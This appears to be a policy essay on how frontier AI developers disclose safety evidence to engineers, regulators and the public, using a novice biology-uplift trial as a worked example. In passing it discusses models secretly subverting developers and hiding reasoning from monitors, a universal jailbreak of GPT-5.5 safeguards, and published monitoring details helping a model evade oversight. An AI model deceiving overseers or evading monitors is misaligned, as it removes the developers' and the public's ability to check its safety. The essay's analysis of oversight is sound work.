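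A few outsiders can now read more. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), sets out their terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
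| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Relevant versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documentation and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

Transluce is the only one of these organizations whose stated access includes safety case documentation. Its first assessment lasts six weeks. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may hear least about the models that customers can't test. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so its work will probably help engineers more than it helps outsiders judge a safety case.

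Apollo's assessment is the easiest to relate to a safety argument because it tests four explicit claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests did not provoke subversion, that models did not attempt it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts is weaker evidence that there were none, so an assessor who found a problem with detection would have to reconsider the other results too.

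Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed because it is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Such an explanation is more useful to readers than the empty brackets that mark removed text in an American reactor document.

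The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact. But an engineer's warning, like the early questions at Boeing about a faulty sensor, might reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

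The agreements offer less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said the company would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the projects are short, that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. It calls the agreements a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

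Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. KJZZ reports that OpenAI says it dismissed them for violating policies on sensitive information, which they dispute, and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. The dispute gives the three a reason to distrust the company, but they also know its internal records better than most critics do.

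In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Outside assessors reading thousands of pages for the first time depend on those employees to tell them which pages to doubt. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may answer an assessor's question without saying which page to check.

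## What the law makes frontier AI developers give authorities and the public

OpenAI chose its own assessors and can change the terms for the next phase. A developer can also stop making voluntary disclosures. The European Union and several American states now require frontier developers to disclose certain documents. These laws differ in what a developer files with an authority, what it publishes, what it may redact and who can see the unredacted version.

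### The European Union: a full report and a summary

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but doesn't specify how. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one accepted method. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance another way.

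A signatory writes a Model Report for each model and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory also publishes a summarised version if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Content | Model Report, for the AI Office | Summarised version, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Why the developer considers the risk acceptable | Detailed justification, with safety margins | Not required |
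| Conditions under which that justification would no longer hold | Required | Not required |
| Results of the risk assessment | In detail, with sample inputs and outputs from the tests | High-level description |
| Safeguards | In detail | High-level description |
| What the developer may remove | Only what national security law requires | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken the safeguards |

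The AI Office's copy is more useful than most filings because it includes samples of the model's answers. A developer has to include at least five, chosen at random, from each relevant test, so an official can check whether the developer scored them sensibly. Five samples could easily miss a rare failure, but the AI Act also lets the Commission request more information and, if that isn't enough, run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission's power to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, was due to begin in August 2026.

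The published summary can leave out the developer's argument for why the model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that the risk of its model helping someone build a biological weapon is acceptable because a filter blocks nearly all dangerous answers. It adds that this justification would fail if anyone found a single jailbreak that worked on every topic. The summary could report only that the developer tested the model for biological misuse and installed a filter. This would be true, but a reader who later saw such a jailbreak on social media wouldn't know that the developer's reason for releasing the model no longer held.

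Like the Seveso III rules for chemical plants, the Code lets companies give the public a summary instead of the full text. The simplest improvement would be to require two more sentences in the summary, one giving the developer's main reason for accepting the risk and one giving the condition most likely to undermine that reason. Neither would normally reveal a trade secret, although a developer might have to describe the condition in general terms to avoid helping an attacker.

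Engineers can use the list of conditions in the same way as the stated assumption in a safety case. The Code requires a developer to update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. An engineer who connects a model to better software can check the list to see whether the change affects that justification. The Code was written to inform the AI Office, however, so engineers can do this only if the developer lets them read the report.

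### California: four documents and no full version

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, shows that most of its duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10^26 computing operations. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

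These companies have to produce four kinds of document:

- A frontier AI framework, which the company publishes and must follow. It covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's own use of its models. The company reviews it every year and must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
- A transparency report, which the company publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.
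- A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the company sends in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing.
- A report on any critical safety incident, which goes to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

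The EU's AI Office receives a full report, while California's officials routinely receive summaries. A California official who doubted a sentence in a quarterly summary would have to ask the company for the assessment behind it, and SB 53 gives officials no express right to demand it. California's regime therefore fails the regulator's test from the first section unless the company cooperates or the state uses other powers.

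SB 53 also leaves a gap for models that never reach customers. A company "deploys" a model under the law when it makes the model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled, doesn't require a transparency report if only employees use it. The Office of Emergency Services would learn about it from a summary that might arrive three months later. Only staff who need the information may read the summary, and the public can't obtain it under California's records law.

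Legislators justified the exemption by saying that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption also prevents a dispute like Waymo's over its permit documents. But it covers the whole summary, including any part that could be published without harm. From 2027 the office must issue an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, but it does not have to issue a similar report on internal use. Europe has much the same gap, because a Model Report is not due until a model goes on the market.

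### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

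For example, a company might write in a transparency report that a model helped [ ] out of 40 volunteers complete a step in making a toxin. Beside the gap, the company would explain that it had removed a test result because attackers could use the number to judge how useful the model was. Readers would at least know that the missing item was a result, and could ask why publishing the number would be more dangerous than revealing that the company ran the test.

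Unlike an American reactor company, the developer can make redactions without an official's agreement, and no official automatically receives the original. The retention rule therefore helps mainly after something has gone wrong, when the attorney general could seek the original in an investigation or lawsuit. The rule is still useful, since investigators worked out what happened with the 737 MAX largely from records Boeing had kept.

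The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements, including exaggerations in public texts, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. A large developer that breaks this rule or fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

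SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee could therefore alert the state to a misleading redaction that officials had missed. Large companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. SB 53 does not give employees a right to see the company's risk assessments, whereas safety representatives for British offshore workers may read the full safety case.

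### How much detail a framework needs

A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company could comply with a thin framework as long as it addressed every required subject and did what it promised.

The penalty for breaking those promises can encourage companies to word them vaguely. "We will commission an outside test of every new model before release" is easy to enforce because a regulator can check whether each test took place, whereas "We consult outside experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI already keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, although a good reason for doing so is to show regulators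 clearly what the law covers.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists choices California must make early. These include how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents. The researchers expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

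Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an experiment in producing evidence, which they see as a way to act before anyone knows which detailed rules would work. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues also think California needs stronger institutions for evaluating AI and more information on serious incidents.

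Officials can check a framework only if its promises are specific enough for someone with access to the company's records to tell whether each one was kept. A published framework could meet this minimum by stating which result triggers a stronger safeguard, who decides and how soon, while leaving the test questions in a confidential annex. More detail might help an engineer, but it would make the framework longer for everyone else, and the framework would go out of date sooner.

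The Carnegie study is itself written in layers. Part 1 is for people who want a general understanding, the chapter introductions go one level deeper and should be enough to follow each chapter's core argument, and the full chapters are for people carrying out the law. Layering is easier in a policy study like this than in a safety case, because the study contains no secrets and doesn't need revising whenever a model changes.

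The list of contributors also shows how hard it may be to find reviewers with no ties to the industry. Since the study, one author has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser on the study has moved to OpenAI. A fourth contributor works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. The study discloses these affiliations, and people with such experience know how the work is done. But a state that wants independent checks will have to set rules for people who move between writing the law, applying it and working under it.

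### New York, Illinois and California's proposed changes

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the strictest state proposals for regulating frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. This helps explain why the state laws mostly require disclosure and don't make developers wait for approval.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so it also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

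In June 2025, New York legislators passed a bill that would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for a developer's safety protocol with no redactions except those federal law required. California could easily add a similar right to SB 53, because developers already have to keep the originals. Officials usually wouldn't need to use it, but developers would have less reason to redact something merely embarrassing if they knew officials could ask for the original.

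Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor can read far more than the public can, and could check that a published summary matches the company's records, as a notified body does for a medical implant. But if the auditor only has to decide whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in audits of military safety cases. An auditor of a frontier model should also have to say whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk.

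California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations he had requested in a September executive order. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, not companies, would set baseline standards under these recommendations. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

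Two recently signed laws provide part of what this would require. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. State standards would also address the Assembly's point about SB 53. They would particularly help lay readers, who can more easily find out whether a model met a public standard than judge a company's argument that its own standard was high enough.

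The recommendations would also expand incident reporting beyond SB 53's definitions, which cover deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, would probably have to qualify under the deception definition. A developer could argue in good faith that it didn't, and officials would then receive no report of an event that might have disproved part of the developer's safety argument.

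### British proposals for evidence before release

Britain has the AI Security Institute but no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. That cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about the model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including a lack of independent verification of safety claims and a lack of safety evidence before release.

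To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill brought before Parliament next session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the main duties. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A regulator separate from the institute could require independent verification, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit release.

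Together, these duties would do most of what a safety case does. The developer would have to make a claim and support it, someone independent would challenge it, and the claim would lapse when circumstances changed. Including changes of use is particularly sensible, because a new use can undermine a safety claim even if the model stays the same. But a developer could still "substantiate" a claim with only a folder of test results, so the bill would also need to require an explanation of why those results are enough.

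The committee would divide responsibility to suit the three groups of readers. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies now apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee argues that the public has a right to know who decides on the limits, what evidence supports them, how to challenge them and who steps in when a company exceeds them. A short public document could cover all four points without including any test scripts.

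One weakness of the plan, which the committee acknowledges, is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could refuse to let a company offer a model in Britain, but would find it much harder to stop the company from training it in California.

The government hasn't adopted the plan, though Prime Minister Andy Burnham endorsed some of the same principles on 30 November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for international agreement that developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. He also asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, so the public could read the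 same warning. But a general duty to inform governments and the public doesn't settle which of them should get the evidence.

### American tests under unpublished rules

In August 2026, AI safety advocates objected to the secrecy of a federal framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details, Semafor reported. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

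Semafor's columnist partly agreed with their objection. Nobody approves medicines by secret methods or tests cars in secret, he accepted, and a wholly secret process does little to build confidence. But he thought the critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a settled method, because none exists yet. He compared the current situation to aviation in the 1920s, decades before regulation and experience made flying safe. He thought the tests were mainly useful for warning the government early about what models can do. Those warnings may help it with both cyber defence and attack, so it has reason to keep the results private.

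His argument justifies secrecy about the test questions and about a newly discovered way to break into a power grid, but it is a weaker reason to conceal the procedure. The government could publish which models it tests, who tests them, what sort of result would lead it to object and what happens then. If it doesn't yet know what result should stop a release, it could reasonably tell the public that too. The European Medicines Agency keeps commercial secrets out of its assessment reports and still explains how it reached its decision.

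Publishing the scope of the checks would also let outsiders debate it. According to Semafor, Politico's sources said that the checks would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. Unless outsiders know exactly which models are exempt, they can't tell whether the exemption is a sensible use of limited staff or misses a cheap model that can do nearly as much harm.

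Thirty days is also a short time for testing. Belgium's nuclear regulator took six years to get a complete safety file for one repository, though that facility has to last for centuries. An American tester with a month and no organised argument would spend much of the time working out what the developer was claiming. The federal testing centre also has little money for this work. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story. A developer's safety case would save the testers time, provided they could still test things it didn't mention.

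### Who would check OpenAI's proposed thresholds

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before building a more powerful system. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, Anews reported. OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and argued that common standards would let every developer be cautious without falling behind.

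The account in Anews names no authority, auditor or other reader who would receive the demonstration. This omission matters because each developer would hold back only if it believed its rivals were meeting the same standard. Rivals therefore have the strongest interest in seeing the proof, but they are also the people a developer least wants to show how its monitoring works. The public could read a general description, but a detailed one might help an attacker, or a model trained on the published text, avoid the monitors.

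An independent reviewer with access to every participating developer would be the best recipient of the proof, unless a regulator had the power to stop a training run when the proof was poor. The reviewer could apply one standard to all the developers and publish the result with reasons, much as Apollo may explain how a removed passage affects its conclusions about OpenAI. Neither the Model Report nor SB 53's transparency report would arrive early enough, because both are tied to a model's release. The Commons committee's regulator, with power over training, would fit OpenAI's proposal more closely than anything now in force.

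### Which regimes require a safety case

The table includes proposals as well as laws. "Engineers" means the developer's own staff, who usually have internal records beyond anything listed here.

| Regime | Engineers | Authority | Public | Safety case required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Conditions that would undermine the justification, if they may read the Model Report | Full Model Report | Summary where necessary, without a duty to include the justification | Nearly |
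| California SB 53 | Framework the company must follow; protection for staff who report dangers | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Framework and transparency reports, possibly redacted | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Findings of an audit, if the company shares them | Oversight supported by independent audits | Disclosure similar in approach to California's | No |
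| Commons committee's proposal | New assessment after a material change | Substantiated safety claims and independent verification | Who decides on the limits, the evidence for them and how to challenge them | Close, depending on the bill |
| American federal testing | Test results, if the government shares them | The model, 30 days before release | Little about the method | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | Thresholds for training | Recipient unclear | Recipient unclear | Possibly |

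None of the laws requires a safety case in the strict sense. The Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice comes closest. The developer has to state that the risk is acceptable, justify this in detail, supply test results and say what would undermine the justification. But the Code doesn't require developers to link each claim to its own evidence, so they could comply by writing a long narrative in which an engineer would struggle to trace claims to evidence. The Code also binds only the companies that signed it, though others may find the Model Report the easiest way to satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act.

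A developer could use one safety case for most of these duties, submitting the full version as the Model Report and drawing California's summaries and the public texts from it. The laws also allow a developer to write a separate account for each authority, and no authority is responsible for comparing the accounts.

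## Testing one frontier AI safety case against its three groups of readers

A developer that bases all these documents on one safety case has to state each claim so that engineers, regulators and the public can all use it. One claim that matters to all three groups is "This model gives novices little help with dangerous laboratory work." If it is false, an amateur might be able to use the model to make a virus.

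The claim of "little help" is too vague to test because experts have not agreed how much help is too much. The developer could define it as help that less than doubles a novice's chance of completing a typical laboratory task. Doubling is only an illustration, but the argument needs some limit that a measured result could exceed.

### What the trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial on the subject. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

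The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they therefore ran a further analysis that combined all five tasks.

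| Measure | Success with AI relative to success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, combined analysis | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Typical task, combined analysis | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Every estimate is below the limit of 2, but the upper bounds all exceed it. For a typical task, the published figures imply roughly a 13% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2, if the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. That assumption seems reasonable because it also gives an 85% chance that AI helped at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.

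A developer could truthfully write that a randomised trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI. Many readers would take this to mean that AI made no difference, which the trial did not show. They also wouldn't learn that 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, or that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the figure of 1.42 alone would also mislead them, because it leaves out that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

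The trial also doesn't directly support a claim about "this model". Participants could switch among three companies' models, so the results don't show the effect of any one model. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so a released product might help less, but newer models and specialised biology software might help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

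### The same finding for three readers

The engineer's version could be an entry in the master case:

> The claim that the model less than doubles a novice's chance of completing a typical task is still open. The estimate is 1.42 times, but the upper bound of 2.62 exceeds the limit of 2. The evidence depends on the assumptions that the model is no more useful in a laboratory than the models of mid-2025, that users have no specialised biology tools, and that users have had only a few hours' training in prompting. The claim needs rechecking if any of these changes.

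An engineer who wants to connect the model to software that designs DNA can see at once that doing so would break assumption (b). The word "open" matters as much here as it did on the Nimrod, because it stops a colleague from citing the claim as settled.

A regulator needs the same entry with a way to challenge it. The regulator's version would add the number of successes in each group, the low chance of detecting a doubling, and the changes the researchers made along the way:

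> The researchers lowered the threshold for successful virus production after the study ended but before they knew which participants had used AI. They chose the combined analysis after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study, and staff at several AI developers helped design it. The analysis plan and code are public. The developer has no trial of its current model and relies on the attached comparison of test scores.

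None of this discredits the trial. The researchers explained that the original threshold was unrealistic given the small amounts of material they could supply, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced the samples. But a regulator should hear about such choices from the developer instead of finding them alone. The last sentence of the entry may be the most important, because it identifies the step from the models in the trial to the model awaiting release.

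The public version has to be much shorter without dropping the open status:

> Our goal is for our AI to raise a beginner's chance of success at risky laboratory work to less than double what it would be without AI. We can't yet show that we meet this goal. In a 2025 study of 153 people, very few completed the main tasks, with or without AI. The best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could be as high as 2.6, or AI could have made no difference. The study used older AI models. Outside experts have read the details we left out, and their objections are below.

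These are sketches that nobody has tested on readers. A developer could test the public version the way drug companies test their leaflets, by asking 20 people whether the company has shown that its model stays under the limit. If several wrongly say yes, the text needs rewriting, however readable it is. The developer could test the engineers' version by asking which claims to recheck if users gain access to a new biology tool.

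### Sorting the evidence

The three versions differ mainly in how much evidence comes with them. For this claim a developer could sort the evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Treatment | Who should see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The limit, the results with their intervals, the analysis plan | Publish | |
| The assumptions and the reviewers' objections | Publish, in general terms where a detail would help an attacker | Authority, independent reviewers |
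| Chat logs that show which questions produced useful answers | Withhold as an information hazard | Authority and reviewers with secure storage |
| Known ways round the filters | Withhold as an information hazard | The same, and the engineers who repair the filters |
| Training methods and the design of the filters | Withhold as a trade secret | Authority, and reviewers with no ties to a competitor |
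| Scores of unreleased models | Depends on what they reveal | Authority, independent reviewers |

Trade secrets and hazardous chat logs are kept secret for different reasons, so they need different precautions. A trade secret loses its value once competitors catch up, and a reviewer who doesn't work for a competitor can safely read it. A hazardous chat log may stay dangerous for years, and even an honest reviewer could leak it by storing it carelessly.

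Some information is both commercially sensitive and risky to publish. In November 2026 METR published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with many passages removed at the company's request. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but a reader can't tell which one justified a given redaction. A company has an incentive to cite danger when its real concern is competition, because danger sounds more public-spirited. It should therefore give a reason for each redaction, and a reviewer should confirm it.

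Someone other than the author can also decide what is too dangerous to publish. For the laboratory trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent. The paper still gives more detail than a cautious developer might have chosen to publish, since it states which tasks AI helped with most and where it failed. It only summarises the chat logs, which seems the right limit.

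### Keeping the versions in agreement

Every version of the claim needs revising when the evidence or the model changes, and someone has to check that the versions still agree. If a developer writes n documents separately, any two could disagree, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If one document is a master case and the others derive from it, the developer only needs to compare each of the other n − 1 documents with the master.

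| Documents | Comparisons if written separately | Comparisons with a master case | With six model releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 or 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 90 or 30 |

The three documents could be the versions above. A large developer could easily have six: an internal safety case, a European Model Report, a quarterly summary for California, a risk report, a system card and a short public account. A master case saves little work for three documents but removes two-thirds of the work for six.

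Six releases a year is about the pace Mowshowitz described at Anthropic, and the laboratory trial shows how quickly evidence ages at that pace. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial's eight weeks, and the researchers gave both to the participants. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other two weeks earlier, so the trial was already out of date as evidence about the newest models when it was published.

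An estimate can also change between documents. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. A later card for a smaller model implied about 1.7, and about six weeks after the first card, an estimate that included unreleased models reached about 1.9. Each figure may have been reasonable at the time, but someone who read only the first card would have the wrong impression by November.

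The formulas count comparisons without measuring how long they take, and they assume that every pair of documents covers the same claims. A master case can also spread an error to every version. If its author types the upper bound as 1.62 instead of 2.62, every version will agree with the master and wrongly report that the claim passes. If two authors had each taken the figure directly from the trial, a typo by one would probably make their documents disagree, and a reader might notice. A developer with a master case therefore also needs someone who didn't write it to check it against the original evidence.

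### What safety engineers would add

So far the argument rests on one trial and a comparison of test scores. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, would regard that as far too narrow. They warn of "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. They also object to judging a model only at release, as this case does, and want the argument to continue until the developer withdraws the system.

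Their method starts with a hazard, which the developer eliminates if possible. If not, the developer makes harm less likely or less severe, records what it did, and has a named risk owner decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They sketch how this would work for weapons. A model can help someone make a weapon because it learned from text on relevant subjects, and there is too much training data for the developer to remove all such text. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept the side effects, such as the model flattering its users more.

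Under this method, the trial would be one of several pieces of evidence for the laboratory claim. The case would also have to explain what the developer left out of the training text, how well the filters work, who can use the model without them, and how staff look for misuse after release. The trial can't support any claim about the filters because the models ran without them.

Evidence about filters has to concern the version that people use. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyberattacks, and its experts found a universal jailbreak within six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. The original test was sound evidence, but only about a version that OpenAI no longer planned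 to release.

In *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), the York researchers take the point about use further by considering general-purpose models inside larger systems, such as assistants that talk to patients or software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They note that such models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which depend on a specific setting. A developer that offers one model to millions of people can't describe a setting nearly as precisely as a hospital, which can at least say who will use its assistant and for what.

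In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that safety engineering methods transfer to frontier AI at all. He is himself a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community. Safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is safe under stated conditions, usually when used as intended rather than by an attacker. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems work.

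The laboratory claim illustrates part of the difficulty because it is entirely about misuse. If the boundary includes only the model, the case leaves out users who combine the model with other software. If it includes the user's laboratory, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits when they expect many quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to frontier AI and note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with attackers.

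Long's objection is strongest against future systems that might pursue goals of their own. Much of the York method works without a theory of intelligence when the claim is about novices in a laboratory. A developer can name a risk owner and keep a log of open hazards now. It can also apply the British principle of reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle is particularly useful when the evidence doesn't show whether a limit has been passed. If adding a filter would take little effort and reduce the danger, the developer should add it whether the true ratio is 1.4 or 2.6.

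### Whether a better format can repair weak evidence

No format can narrow the interval from 0.74 to 2.62. To lower the upper bound to 2 with the same estimate, the researchers would need roughly three times as many participants, or about 490. They might need more, because extra participants wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks. The larger trial would also take months, during which developers would release more models.

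Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence throughout development. Both are partly right. A developer with a fixed budget might learn more from a second trial than from six well-matched documents, but without a stated limit, nobody could tell whether the second trial had been large enough.

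A good format can make a weakness hard to hide. A developer could get the claim to pass by raising the limit from 2 to 3, without any new evidence. If the old limit is public and traceable, a reader will notice the change and can ask for the reason. The developer could also narrow "novices" to "novices without specialist software", which is acceptable if every version uses the new wording and something else covers the people left out.

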